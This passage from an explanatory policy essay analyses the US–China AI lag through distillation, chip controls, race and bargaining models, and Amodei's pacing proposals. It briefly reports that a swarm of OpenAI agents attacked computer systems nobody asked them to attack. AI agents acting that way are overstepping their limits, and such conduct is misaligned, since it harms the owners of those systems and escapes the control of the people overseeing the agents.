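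The most direct evidence that distillation matters is the delay of GLM-5.5. An anonymous source told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Lambert predicted in February that blocking distillation completely would be almost impossible, but partial blocking seems to have had an effect. This is only one person's account, though, and a company behind schedule may prefer to blame outsiders. Z.ai also still released GLM-5.4 on 23 November.

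Changes in the pace of progress are weaker evidence. Scaling01 found that Moonshot and Z.ai had been improving faster than the US leaders on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, and considered whether large-scale distillation had begun then. But following is easier than leading, developers can train for the skills the index measures, and scaling01 looked at the two Chinese companies that had improved fastest. Scaling01 did not consider this a good estimate either.

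There is also disagreement about whether distilled models are as good as they look. A White House memorandum of 23 April said that they "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but can seem comparable on selected benchmarks. If that is correct, distillation has reduced the measured gap more than the real one. Lebovic replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026) that the memorandum's claim had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, and gave the cyber capabilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

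Distillation probably shortens the lag, most of all in skills, such as tool use, where one US model is clearly better than the rest. It is unlikely to account for most of what Chinese models can do, since Moonshot and DeepSeek have published effective methods of their own.

### Access to chips

Chips are the other main thing Chinese developers get from the United States and its allies. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for overseas data centres that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips. Chinese companies had been able to use Nvidia's products without importing them by renting such chips abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that more than a third of the compute available to Chinese companies early in the year was abroad.

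Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the compute it trains on and prefers overseas providers, as Faisal reports. According to the Reuters report in The Business Times, people familiar with the company said Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. K3 came out in July 2026, so this would delay K4 from about January 2027 to July 2027 or later.

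A six-month delay at Moonshot would add six months to China's lag only if no other Chinese company released anything better in the meantime. Alibaba and DeepSeek came close to K3 within a month of its release. But the rule could affect several companies at once. The Business Times also mentions a report that a contractor ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Malaysian data centre.

The effect on China as a whole should be smaller than the effect on Moonshot. If Chinese companies lost all the overseas compute in ChinaTalk's estimate, the ratio of US to Chinese compute would rise by a factor of 1.6. In the simple compute model, that would add a little over two months to the lag. The real effect could be smaller if the government grants licences or companies evade the rule, and larger if the chips abroad are the ones best suited to training.

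Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could reach nine months. The ECI has mostly shown a lag of four to six months in 2026, so this would be an increase of three to five months. The loss of overseas chips would explain about half of that increase, and better safeguards against distillation could explain the rest. Nine months is therefore a plausible upper estimate for 2027 if both restrictions hold. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also discusses the two restrictions together, as a threat to methods that Chinese developers have long relied on.

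Anthropic has argued for both kinds of restriction and has published two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States tightens chip controls, disrupts distillation and keeps its lead. In the other, the United States leaves the loopholes open and Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competition, so the scenarios are better read as a case for a policy than as a neutral forecast.

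The opposing view is that restrictions help China by forcing it to replace US technology. A speaker quoted in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* reported that many people in China thought the Biden administration's chip controls had only helped Chinese companies. The speaker described quiet confidence that China would build the chips, data centres and power supply it needed, even if getting the most advanced chipmaking machines took years.

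The reasoning behind this view is sensible. When Chinese developers can't get Nvidia's chips, they have to buy from Huawei, which then has more money to invest and more users to find faults in its software. Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute during a pause in Nvidia's exports. Scarcity also gives developers a reason to use their chips more efficiently. Z.ai says a new design allows GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, to match models with two to three trillion.

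However, Huawei can't quickly meet extra demand because it is short of high-bandwidth memory. In *Why America Wins*, AI Futures Project expects the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, and China to keep smuggling some chips. Epoch AI thinks the capability gap is unlikely to narrow much within two to three years but is unsure about the longer run. The restrictions could therefore lengthen China's lag until 2028 and still end its need for US chips sooner.

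### If US developers slowed down

The effect of a slowdown is easiest to calculate in months of progress, where one month is what the US frontier gains in a month at full speed:

new lag = old lag + US progress − Chinese progress

Suppose China is five months behind and US developers work at half speed for a year, making six months of progress. Chinese developers would normally make twelve months of progress in that time, since the lag has stayed roughly constant. The next table shows what happens if the United States also cuts off everything Chinese developers borrow.

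| Share of Chinese progress that is borrowed | Chinese progress in the year | Position after a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | China leads by 1 month |
| One third | 8 months | China is 3 months behind |
| Half | 6 months | China is 5 months behind |

The lag stays the same only if Chinese progress slows in the same proportion as US progress. Nobody has measured how much Chinese progress depends on US models. If distillation saves Chinese developers a factor of three in compute, ending it would set them back by about six months, enough to offset what they would gain in a year of US progress at half speed. That setback would happen only once, so if the US spent a second year at half speed, Chinese developers would catch up as fast as if they had never used distillation.

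Parrack is more optimistic because he considers the US lead in compute more important than a few months' lead in research. He estimates that the leading US company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. If their models were equally capable, the US company's research would be about 1.9 times as fast, which implies that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. The US company could match the Chinese company's research speed with less than 30% of its compute, leaving the rest for safety, security and customers.

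The steady lag of recent years seems to contradict this, because the lag should have grown by many months if US research were already 1.9 times as fast. Borrowing from US developers could explain the difference, since catching up is easier than leading and Parrack's estimate applies to companies with equal capabilities. Another possible explanation is that compute speeds up research more now that AI models do some of the work. Epoch AI expects this effect to grow over the next few years, which could widen the gap even if the ratio of compute stayed the same. But it would be risky to base a long slowdown on an advantage that has not yet appeared in the measured gap.

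A slowdown may also delay progress less than expected. Parrack argues that a steadier pace could prevent some of the accidents and cancelled releases that have delayed OpenAI. If a company working at full speed loses two months a year to such setbacks, and a more careful one loses none, the careful company can work about 17% more slowly and make the same progress over the year.

These calculations all assume that the United States can keep its best models to itself. If China stole the weights of a frontier model, the lag could disappear immediately, whatever the borrowed share had been. Parrack cites a 2024 RAND study to support his view that the leading companies are not on course to protect their models against a determined government. He considers the time to fix this one of the main benefits of slowing down.

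## What theory says about the gap and the willingness to bargain

The gap also affects whether two governments would rather race or make an agreement, because what a country loses by slowing down depends on what its rival does in the meantime. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, doesn't give a single answer, because a small gap makes a race more dangerous and an agreement more valuable but also makes secret cheating more tempting.

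### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

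A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, the team's loss when a rival wins. If e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Its two options are worth:

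overtaking ≈ s − Δ

letting the leader win = (1 − e) × s

Overtaking is better for the laggard if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > Δ ÷ e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level up to Δ ÷ e before the laggard prefers to overtake, and can choose complete safety if Δ is at least e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

If e = 0.5 and the lead is 0.1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If it tried 0.5 instead, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning that way is worth about 0.4 to the laggard, compared with 0.25 if it lets the leader win. The leader would then cut its own safety to get back in front, and the laggard would respond, until the leader's safety level fell to 0.2. With a lead of 0.4, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to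 20%.

The model measures the lead in units of safety, not months. A lead of 1 equals the advantage a team would gain by dropping every precaution. For Kimi K3, scaling01's estimates ranged from 1.2 to 6.1 months. If dropping every precaution saved a developer a year, which is an invented figure, those leads would equal 0.1 and 0.51. For e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 80% at a lead of 0.1 and zero at 0.51, so a disagreement over a few months could matter a great deal.

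The lead in the formula is the best team's lead over the next best team, regardless of country. In late 2026, the two highest-ranked models on the Artificial Analysis index both came from American companies. A comfortable lead over China would therefore make a US developer more careful only if something, such as regulation, also restrained its American competitors.

### What an agreement would be worth

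Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a way out of the race to the bottom but do not calculate what one would be worth. Their payoffs can be extended to do this. Suppose a binding agreement forces both teams to choose complete safety. The leader still wins, so it gets 1 and the laggard gets 1 − e. Compared with the race:

leader's gain = 1 − Δ ÷ e

laggard's gain = (1 − e) × (1 − Δ ÷ e)

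Both gains grow as the lead shrinks. But if the leader keeps to complete safety, a laggard that secretly cheats can win with a safety level just below 1 − Δ. The laggard then gets e − Δ more than it would by keeping the agreement, and this difference also grows as the lead shrinks. The leader has no reason to cheat, because it wins anyway. The next table shows the payoffs for e = 0.5.

| Outcome | Leader, lead of 0.1 | Laggard, lead of 0.1 | Leader, lead of 0.4 | Laggard, lead of 0.4 |
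|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Both keep the agreement | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Laggard secretly cheats | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The agreement adds 0.8 to the leader's payoff and 0.4 to the laggard's when the lead is narrow, but only 0.2 and 0.1 when it is wide. Cheating would bring the laggard a further 0.4 with the narrow lead and 0.1 with the wide one. A narrow lead therefore raises both the value of a deal and the need for verification.

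How likely inspectors must be to catch cheating depends on the punishment. If they stop any cheating they find and impose a penalty of 0.2, they need at least a 67% chance of catching the laggard to deter it when the lead is narrow, but only 33% when the lead is wide. If the only punishment is a return to the race, they need a 50% chance in both cases, because a race between close rivals is a harsher punishment than a race between distant ones.

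With that punishment, the required chance of detection always equals e. If e = 1, the laggard values the leader's safe victory no more than a disaster, so it would gain nothing from the agreement, and the inspectors would have to be certain to catch any cheating. To lower e, the leader would have to share some of the benefits of winning. Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing this through shared technologies and joint projects.

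The leader risks more by signing when its lead is large. If it is ahead by 0.4 and the laggard cheats, the leader gets 0.3 instead of the 0.8 from racing. If it is ahead by 0.1 and the laggard cheats, the leader gets 0.45, which is still better than the 0.2 from racing, because the laggard cuts its safety only to 0.9. A leader with a large lead therefore has less to gain from an agreement and more reason to insist on inspections before it signs.

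### When knowing the gap makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues found that better information can increase the risk. They compared teams that know no team's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For two teams with e = 1 and capabilities equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give an average chance of disaster of zero if the teams know neither capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. Teams that discover they are close in capability cut their safety sharply, whereas teams that know nothing can't tell whether cutting it would help.

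Public knowledge of capabilities is sometimes safer than private knowledge. With e = 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if each knows both teams' capabilities.

These results assume that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck:

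chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

Here exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably a small lead results in victory. With a lead of 0.1, the chance of winning is 55% if m is 2, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches Δ ÷ e, its value in the original model.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety is more likely to change the winner. States that learn about their rival compete less if they find they are far apart and take greater risks if they find they are close. In the main numerical example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it.

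Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were making missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build missiles, but by 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. An accurate estimate might have prevented much of the rush. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 shows the opposite effect. It revealed that the race was close, and President Eisenhower then prioritised a satellite programme he had let proceed slowly. The paper has only one example for each combination of a large or small gap and public or private knowledge, so these cases show that the effects are possible, not how common they are.

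The gap between US and Chinese AI is only partly public, because anyone can test released models but only developers know how good their unreleased ones are. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when a new technology builds on an existing one, as most new AI models do. If so, proof that the two countries were almost level could make both less careful, while proof of a large American lead would make them more careful.

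Neither of these models includes attempts to reach an agreement, and information has a different role when the two sides make them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Fudenberg and Koh found, in a game between two firms, that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace. Not knowing a rival's progress may make a race calmer, but it also prevents a government from checking whether the rival is keeping its promises.

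### Why the two sides may fail to agree

Two governments may not reach an agreement even when it would benefit both. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states go to war when fighting is costly and there should therefore always be a settlement that both prefer. His two main explanations are that states have private information they have reason to misrepresent, and that they cannot commit to a deal.

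Suppose two states divide something worth 1, and one of them would win a conflict over it with probability p. That state should accept any share above p minus its cost of conflict, and the other should be willing to give up any share below p plus its own cost. If they agree on p, some division suits both.

Uncertainty about the gap can eliminate that overlap. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 70% chance of winning an AI race, China puts the American chance at 50%, and each expects the race to do it harm equal to 0.05 of what is at stake. The United States will insist on a share of at least 0.65 and China will offer at most 0.55, so they can't agree. Their disagreement about who is ahead matters less if both fear the race more. If each expected harm of 0.15, perhaps because it feared a disaster, the United States would accept 0.55 and China would offer up to 0.65.

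They could try to settle the disagreement by comparing their best models, but each has reason to mislead the other. A country can get better terms by appearing stronger than it is, while a country that is behind may prefer to look weak to avoid new restrictions. Fearon describes a similar problem before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japan's forces were better than Russia believed, but Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it said so, and Japan would have hurt its chances of victory by explaining how it planned to win. A developer that wanted to prove the strength of a secret model would have to give the other side access to it, and the other side could use that access to distill the model.

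Independent tests reduce this problem for released models, but they can't show how fast a country's next models will improve or how much risk its government is willing to take to win.

Fearon's other explanation applies even if both sides know exactly where they stand. A state that is growing stronger can't promise not to demand more later, so a declining state may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage. In Fearon's model, it attacks if:

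d × p₂ − p₁ > c × (1 − d)²

If everything in dispute is worth 1 per period and the declining state values each period at 90% of the one before, all present and future periods together are worth 10 to it. A rise in the other state's chance of winning from 30% now to 33% from the next period on does not cause the declining state to attack, whatever the cost of war. A rise from 30% to 50% does, unless war would cost the declining state more than 15.

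In an AI race, a state that is losing ground could refuse to pause or cut off its rival's chips instead of going to war. The United States has an incentive to do so if Chinese developers are catching up, and China has one if US developers are pulling away. Whether the gap is growing or shrinking can therefore matter more than its size. The lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has shown no clear trend, so each government can find evidence that the other is gaining ground.

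The balance can also shift while both countries observe a pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need 4.4 months.

In Gan's example, available compute doubles every six months, even during a pause. A follower that secretly resumes work after two years can therefore catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12. The less time the leader has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. After about 19 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

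Gan took several inputs from an AI Futures Project scenario and assumed others, so these dates are not forecasts. But the example shows that freezing capabilities is not enough to keep the balance of power from shifting. An agreement that also limited the growth of compute would avoid much of this problem. Fearon similarly notes that a rising state can sometimes prevent an attack by limiting the sources of its new strength.

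### Inspections that reveal too much

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification would probably make an AI agreement more stable, because a country that broke it would find it harder to build up a large lead. But inspections may also reveal things that help the inspecting country win. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) identify this risk as the main obstacle to arms control.

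In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other monitors it. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the first state keeps the deal if:

(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort. G is what a cheating state would gain from success, k is the cost of trying, and S is the most that the other state can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheating state loses the reward if monitors catch it or if it succeeds, since success reveals the cheating.

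For example, with S = 2, G = 8 and k = 0.1, monitoring must detect at least 28% of efforts if λ is 10%, and at least 69% if λ is 20%. A laggard close to the frontier needs less time and fewer chips to overtake, so its chance of success is higher and an agreement needs stricter monitoring.

Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring revealed only cheating, the two states could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the monitored state could open itself up until cheating became pointless. In practice, the inspecting state may learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if some level of openness would deter the monitored state from cheating without tempting the inspecting state to exploit what it learns.

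In one of their examples, Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which they could count through espionage, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspectors.

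For AI, the severity of the trade-off would depend on what inspectors had to see. Coe and Vaynman think a ban on producing fissile material is easier to inspect than a ban on turning it into weapons, because production is slow and happens in a few large plants. Large data centres resemble those plants, but a new training method is more like weapons work, because a small team can develop it in an ordinary office and an inspector who understood it could take the idea back to their own country.

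Each country would want to hide something different from inspectors. American companies would worry that inspectors might learn methods that helped China catch up. A full count of China's chips would include smuggled ones, so the United States could learn where its export controls were failing. Inspections meant to solve the first commitment problem would therefore create a second, because China would have to trust the United States not to use the findings to tighten those controls.

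Uncertainty can also make arms control possible when it comes from domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

### Does parity bring both sides to the table?

The argument that a narrow gap makes countries more willing to bargain rests on the danger of a close race. If neither country can expect to win safely, both gain most from an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, where a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Firms with equal capabilities pause if those capabilities are only moderately above the safe level, but race if they are far above it. At intermediate levels of risk, either pausing or racing can be stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

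This argument holds only if a catastrophe would hurt both sides and their governments take that risk seriously. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states care more about losing than about that risk, they are most likely to race when they are nearly level, because cutting corners is then most likely to decide the outcome. If they care more about the catastrophe, each will pause as long as it trusts the other to pause.

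Parity alone is therefore not enough to produce a bargain. Two evenly matched governments that see AI mainly as a source of power may race harder than unequal ones would. Even if they fear a disaster, they need to observe each other's progress to reach a bargain, because a small secret advance could put either of them ahead. Their chances of reaching one are worst if the winner takes everything, since neither then gains much from letting the other win safely.

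### What a large lead allows

Others see a large lead as the best basis for restraint. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports Dario Amodei's view that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. A larger lead would give them more room to do so. In the race model, a leader that is ahead by at least e can be completely safe without any agreement.

Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* analyses a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares discoveries in other kinds in return. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar exchange. When the rewards for winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is very close would rather try to win, while a leader that is very far ahead has little reason to share.

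Yotov (2025) models transfers of technology with both civilian and military uses from a developed country to a developing one. In the model, the developed country is more likely to block these transfers when the initial gap is larger.

A leader that slows down cannot assume that the laggard will do the same. Roussel and colleagues find conditions in which the leader pauses and the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar behaviour in people, with participants who were behind more likely to choose the unsafe option. *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, but that one that is close behind and very hostile may risk using it before then.

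To make use of its lead, a government must be able to observe progress on both sides well enough to know how far ahead it is and notice in time if the rival speeds up. The ECI lag for a single release is uncertain by a month or two in either direction, so a cautious government with an estimated lead of five months might plan as if it had three. Better measurement could give it more room to slow down even if the lead stayed the same. But if the winner takes everything, even a leader with plenty of room to slow down may prefer to finish the race.

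### Why a laggard might wait

A laggard that expects to catch up can get better terms by negotiating later. This follows from Fearon's model, in which a state demands more as its chance of winning rises. Suppose a laggard could get 30% of the benefits of AI in an agreement today and 45% in a year. Ignoring everything else, it should wait if the risk of a disaster during that year is below one third.

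Waiting makes sense only if nobody wins the race in the meantime. If the winner takes everything and the leader is close to finishing, the laggard may have nothing left to bargain with in a year. A laggard that waits also has to be right about how the gap will change. A Chinese government that expected to lose access to foreign chips would have reason to negotiate before the shortage grew, while one that expected its own chip industry to catch up would have reason to wait. A severe enough shared risk would remove either government's advantage from waiting, but in this example the risk would have to be very high.

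A laggard may also suspect the leader's motives. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage as one of three reasons for negotiating limits, along with disarmament and stability. An offer to freeze AI at its current level would protect the leader's advantage, so the laggard might reject it even if it feared a disaster as much as the leader did. But the laggard could still gain from long negotiations if the leader slowed down during them. The leader can prevent this by continuing at full speed until both sides sign, but the risk then stays high during the talks.

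## How the gap has figured in US and Chinese policy

During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the United States and China were discussing "guardrails" for the most powerful AI models. He thought China was interested because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He said the Chinese had a very advanced AI industry but were "substantially behind us" (The Star, 2026, *Bessent to CNBC*). He doubted that the two sides would be having the same discussions if China were that far ahead.

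Game theory only partly supports this explanation, because a side that is behind but expects to catch up can often do better by waiting. The subject of the talks may explain as much as the gap does. Lawder reported that the delegations planned a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities alarmed many governments. Criminals with such a tool would threaten both countries, whichever was ahead, and the two governments could cooperate against them without slowing their own developers.

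### How US officials used the estimates

CAISI published its eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro two weeks before Bessent spoke. His reported remarks include no number of months, so it is unclear whether he relied on that estimate. He also called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" and did not want to stifle innovation. He used the gap to argue for talks and continued fast development, but not for limits.

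CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation found a large American lead in cyber tasks. In September 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick concluded from it that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and short-sighted, which was mainly an argument for buying American models.

In June 2026 David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the US lead at only six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. The administration was then debating how to release Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 safely. Axios also quoted Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, who thought it arrogant to assume that China had no better models than those it had released. If China did have better models, the published estimates of the US lead were too high, and a slower release could be riskier for the US than those estimates implied.

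Kimi K3 made the US lead look much shorter in July, and the immediate reaction was to look for ways to compete. Chow described three questions that Washington then faced: how tightly to control access to the best US models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get other countries to adopt US technology. None was about reaching an agreement with China. Axios pointed out that restricting Chinese models could protect US companies at home but lose them users abroad.

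On 14 September, Trump called demands for government action to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to the Associated Press's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026).

US export controls have stayed in place through large changes in the estimated gap. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces them to 2021 and 2022, when the US debate shifted from misuse of AI in general to China in particular. The first sweeping controls followed in October 2022. Chow recalls that some experts then put the US lead at three years or more. In November 2026, when the lead was down to months, the Commerce Department extended its licensing rules to overseas data centres. The size of the gap did not decide the policy, because officials could defend controls as a way to keep a large lead in 2022 and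 to rebuild one that had shrunk by 2026.

### Amodei's limit on slowing down

Anthropic's chief executive has tied the pace of development to the US lead more explicitly than any US official. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons to slow down: AI had advanced much faster since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. By pacing, Amodei means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and having outsiders confirm that they do so, not halting training.

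His plan has three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their companies' lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, he expects those projects to pull ahead, take the risks that US companies are avoiding, and perhaps give China military dominance.

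But Amodei also writes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. No recent estimate of the overall lead is that long, so US developers would be several months short of a year even if they used up the whole lead. The lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was mostly four to seven months in 2026, and CAISI's longest estimate was eight months.

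The rest of the time has to come from slowing China, by force or by agreement. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the September essay asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres. In its scenarios for 2028, published in May, Anthropic estimated that such measures, together with action against distillation, could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months, The Decoder reported. Anthropic wanted that lead partly to avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck" race. Such a lead would supply the extra year or two, but the measures would have to work much better than most forecasts suggest, since a lag of nine months is already a high estimate for 2027.

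In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) repeats that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He also supports three bills intended to tighten control over chips. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Amodei as answering the worry about China by saying that the US lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to restrain China.

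Bauschard agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never explains what kind of lead matters. One country could have the best model while the other had more robots, more factories or better cyber defences. Bauschard also warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which considered whether Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt US AI development before the lead became permanent. This is Fearon's commitment problem, and it applies especially to a plan to extend the lead from months to years. The longer lead would give US developers time to be careful, but also give China more reason to act early.

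### How much time the proposals would buy

Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

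Waiting periods would have more effect. Amodei proposes a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. In the next table, the first two columns of delays give Lifland's medians. The last column comes from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

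| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The delays to later milestones are longer because each new model arrives late and then has its own waiting period. But research continues during the wait, because a company can keep using its previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two analyses are not independent, since all the figures come from versions of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. Lifland generously assumes that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

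Anthropic's six-week delay uses up almost none of the American lead, but it adds almost no time for safety work. The 60-to-90-day rule could shorten the lead by two to five months if it bound only US companies and Chinese developers kept their pace. That is most of China's current lag on the ECI and about as much as Amodei's own limit allows. Gould and Bostock point out that it is still well short of the year or two he would like.

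The AI Futures Project thinks even two years would not be enough. Lifland argues that making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence will take many years of slower development. Since the US lead is far shorter than that, the United States probably needs an agreement with China. Lifland and Amodei therefore disagree less about the gap than about how long the safety work will take. If it takes a few months, the present lead is enough. If it takes a year or two, success would depend on tighter chip controls, and if it takes a decade, on China's cooperation.

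In July the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Under Plan A of its *AI 2040* plans, the United States and China negotiate a joint slowdown. Lifland also mentions Plan S as an example of such a deal. Plan B applies if negotiations fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race. The United States would then develop AI as slowly as it could without losing to China, and would try to slow China down too.

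Lifland would pause AI research and development before negotiations start, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The pause would give up some of the US lead before China has promised anything, and Plan B limits this loss only if American negotiators recognise within a few months that China is stalling. Continuing development at full speed during the negotiations would avoid the loss but make an American offer to slow down less believable.

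### Why Beijing sees containment

Chinese officials rejected Amodei's September essay within two days. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, the Associated Press reported. The commerce ministry took the essay as proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan. In an editorial, the state-backed newspaper *Global Times* called the plan a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times (*China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026).

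None of these statements gives the gap in months. Chinese officials mention an American advantage mainly to complain about how the United States uses it. The Associated Press reported that a senior security official that week accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. State media, however, have celebrated how small the gap has become. China can claim to be nearly level when discussing its achievements and still present itself as the victim of a stronger power when discussing controls.

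The scholars *Global Times* interviewed made a more specific objection. Xiang Ligang, a commentator on technology policy, said that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while asking for restrictions on chips, computing power and models that would slow China and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Stan reports both comments. A state newspaper chose these experts, so they can't represent the full range of Chinese opinion, but Xiang's description of the plan is accurate, since Amodei does want both cooperation and controls.

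He would argue that the controls make a slowdown safe for democracies, but they also make it unacceptable to Beijing. This fits the theoretical argument that a laggard will reject a freeze that protects the leader's advantage. Even if the best Chinese models matched the best American ones, Beijing might still object, because China would have far less computing power and export controls would still prevent it from buying more. Its position may therefore depend more on the gap in chips than on the gap in models.

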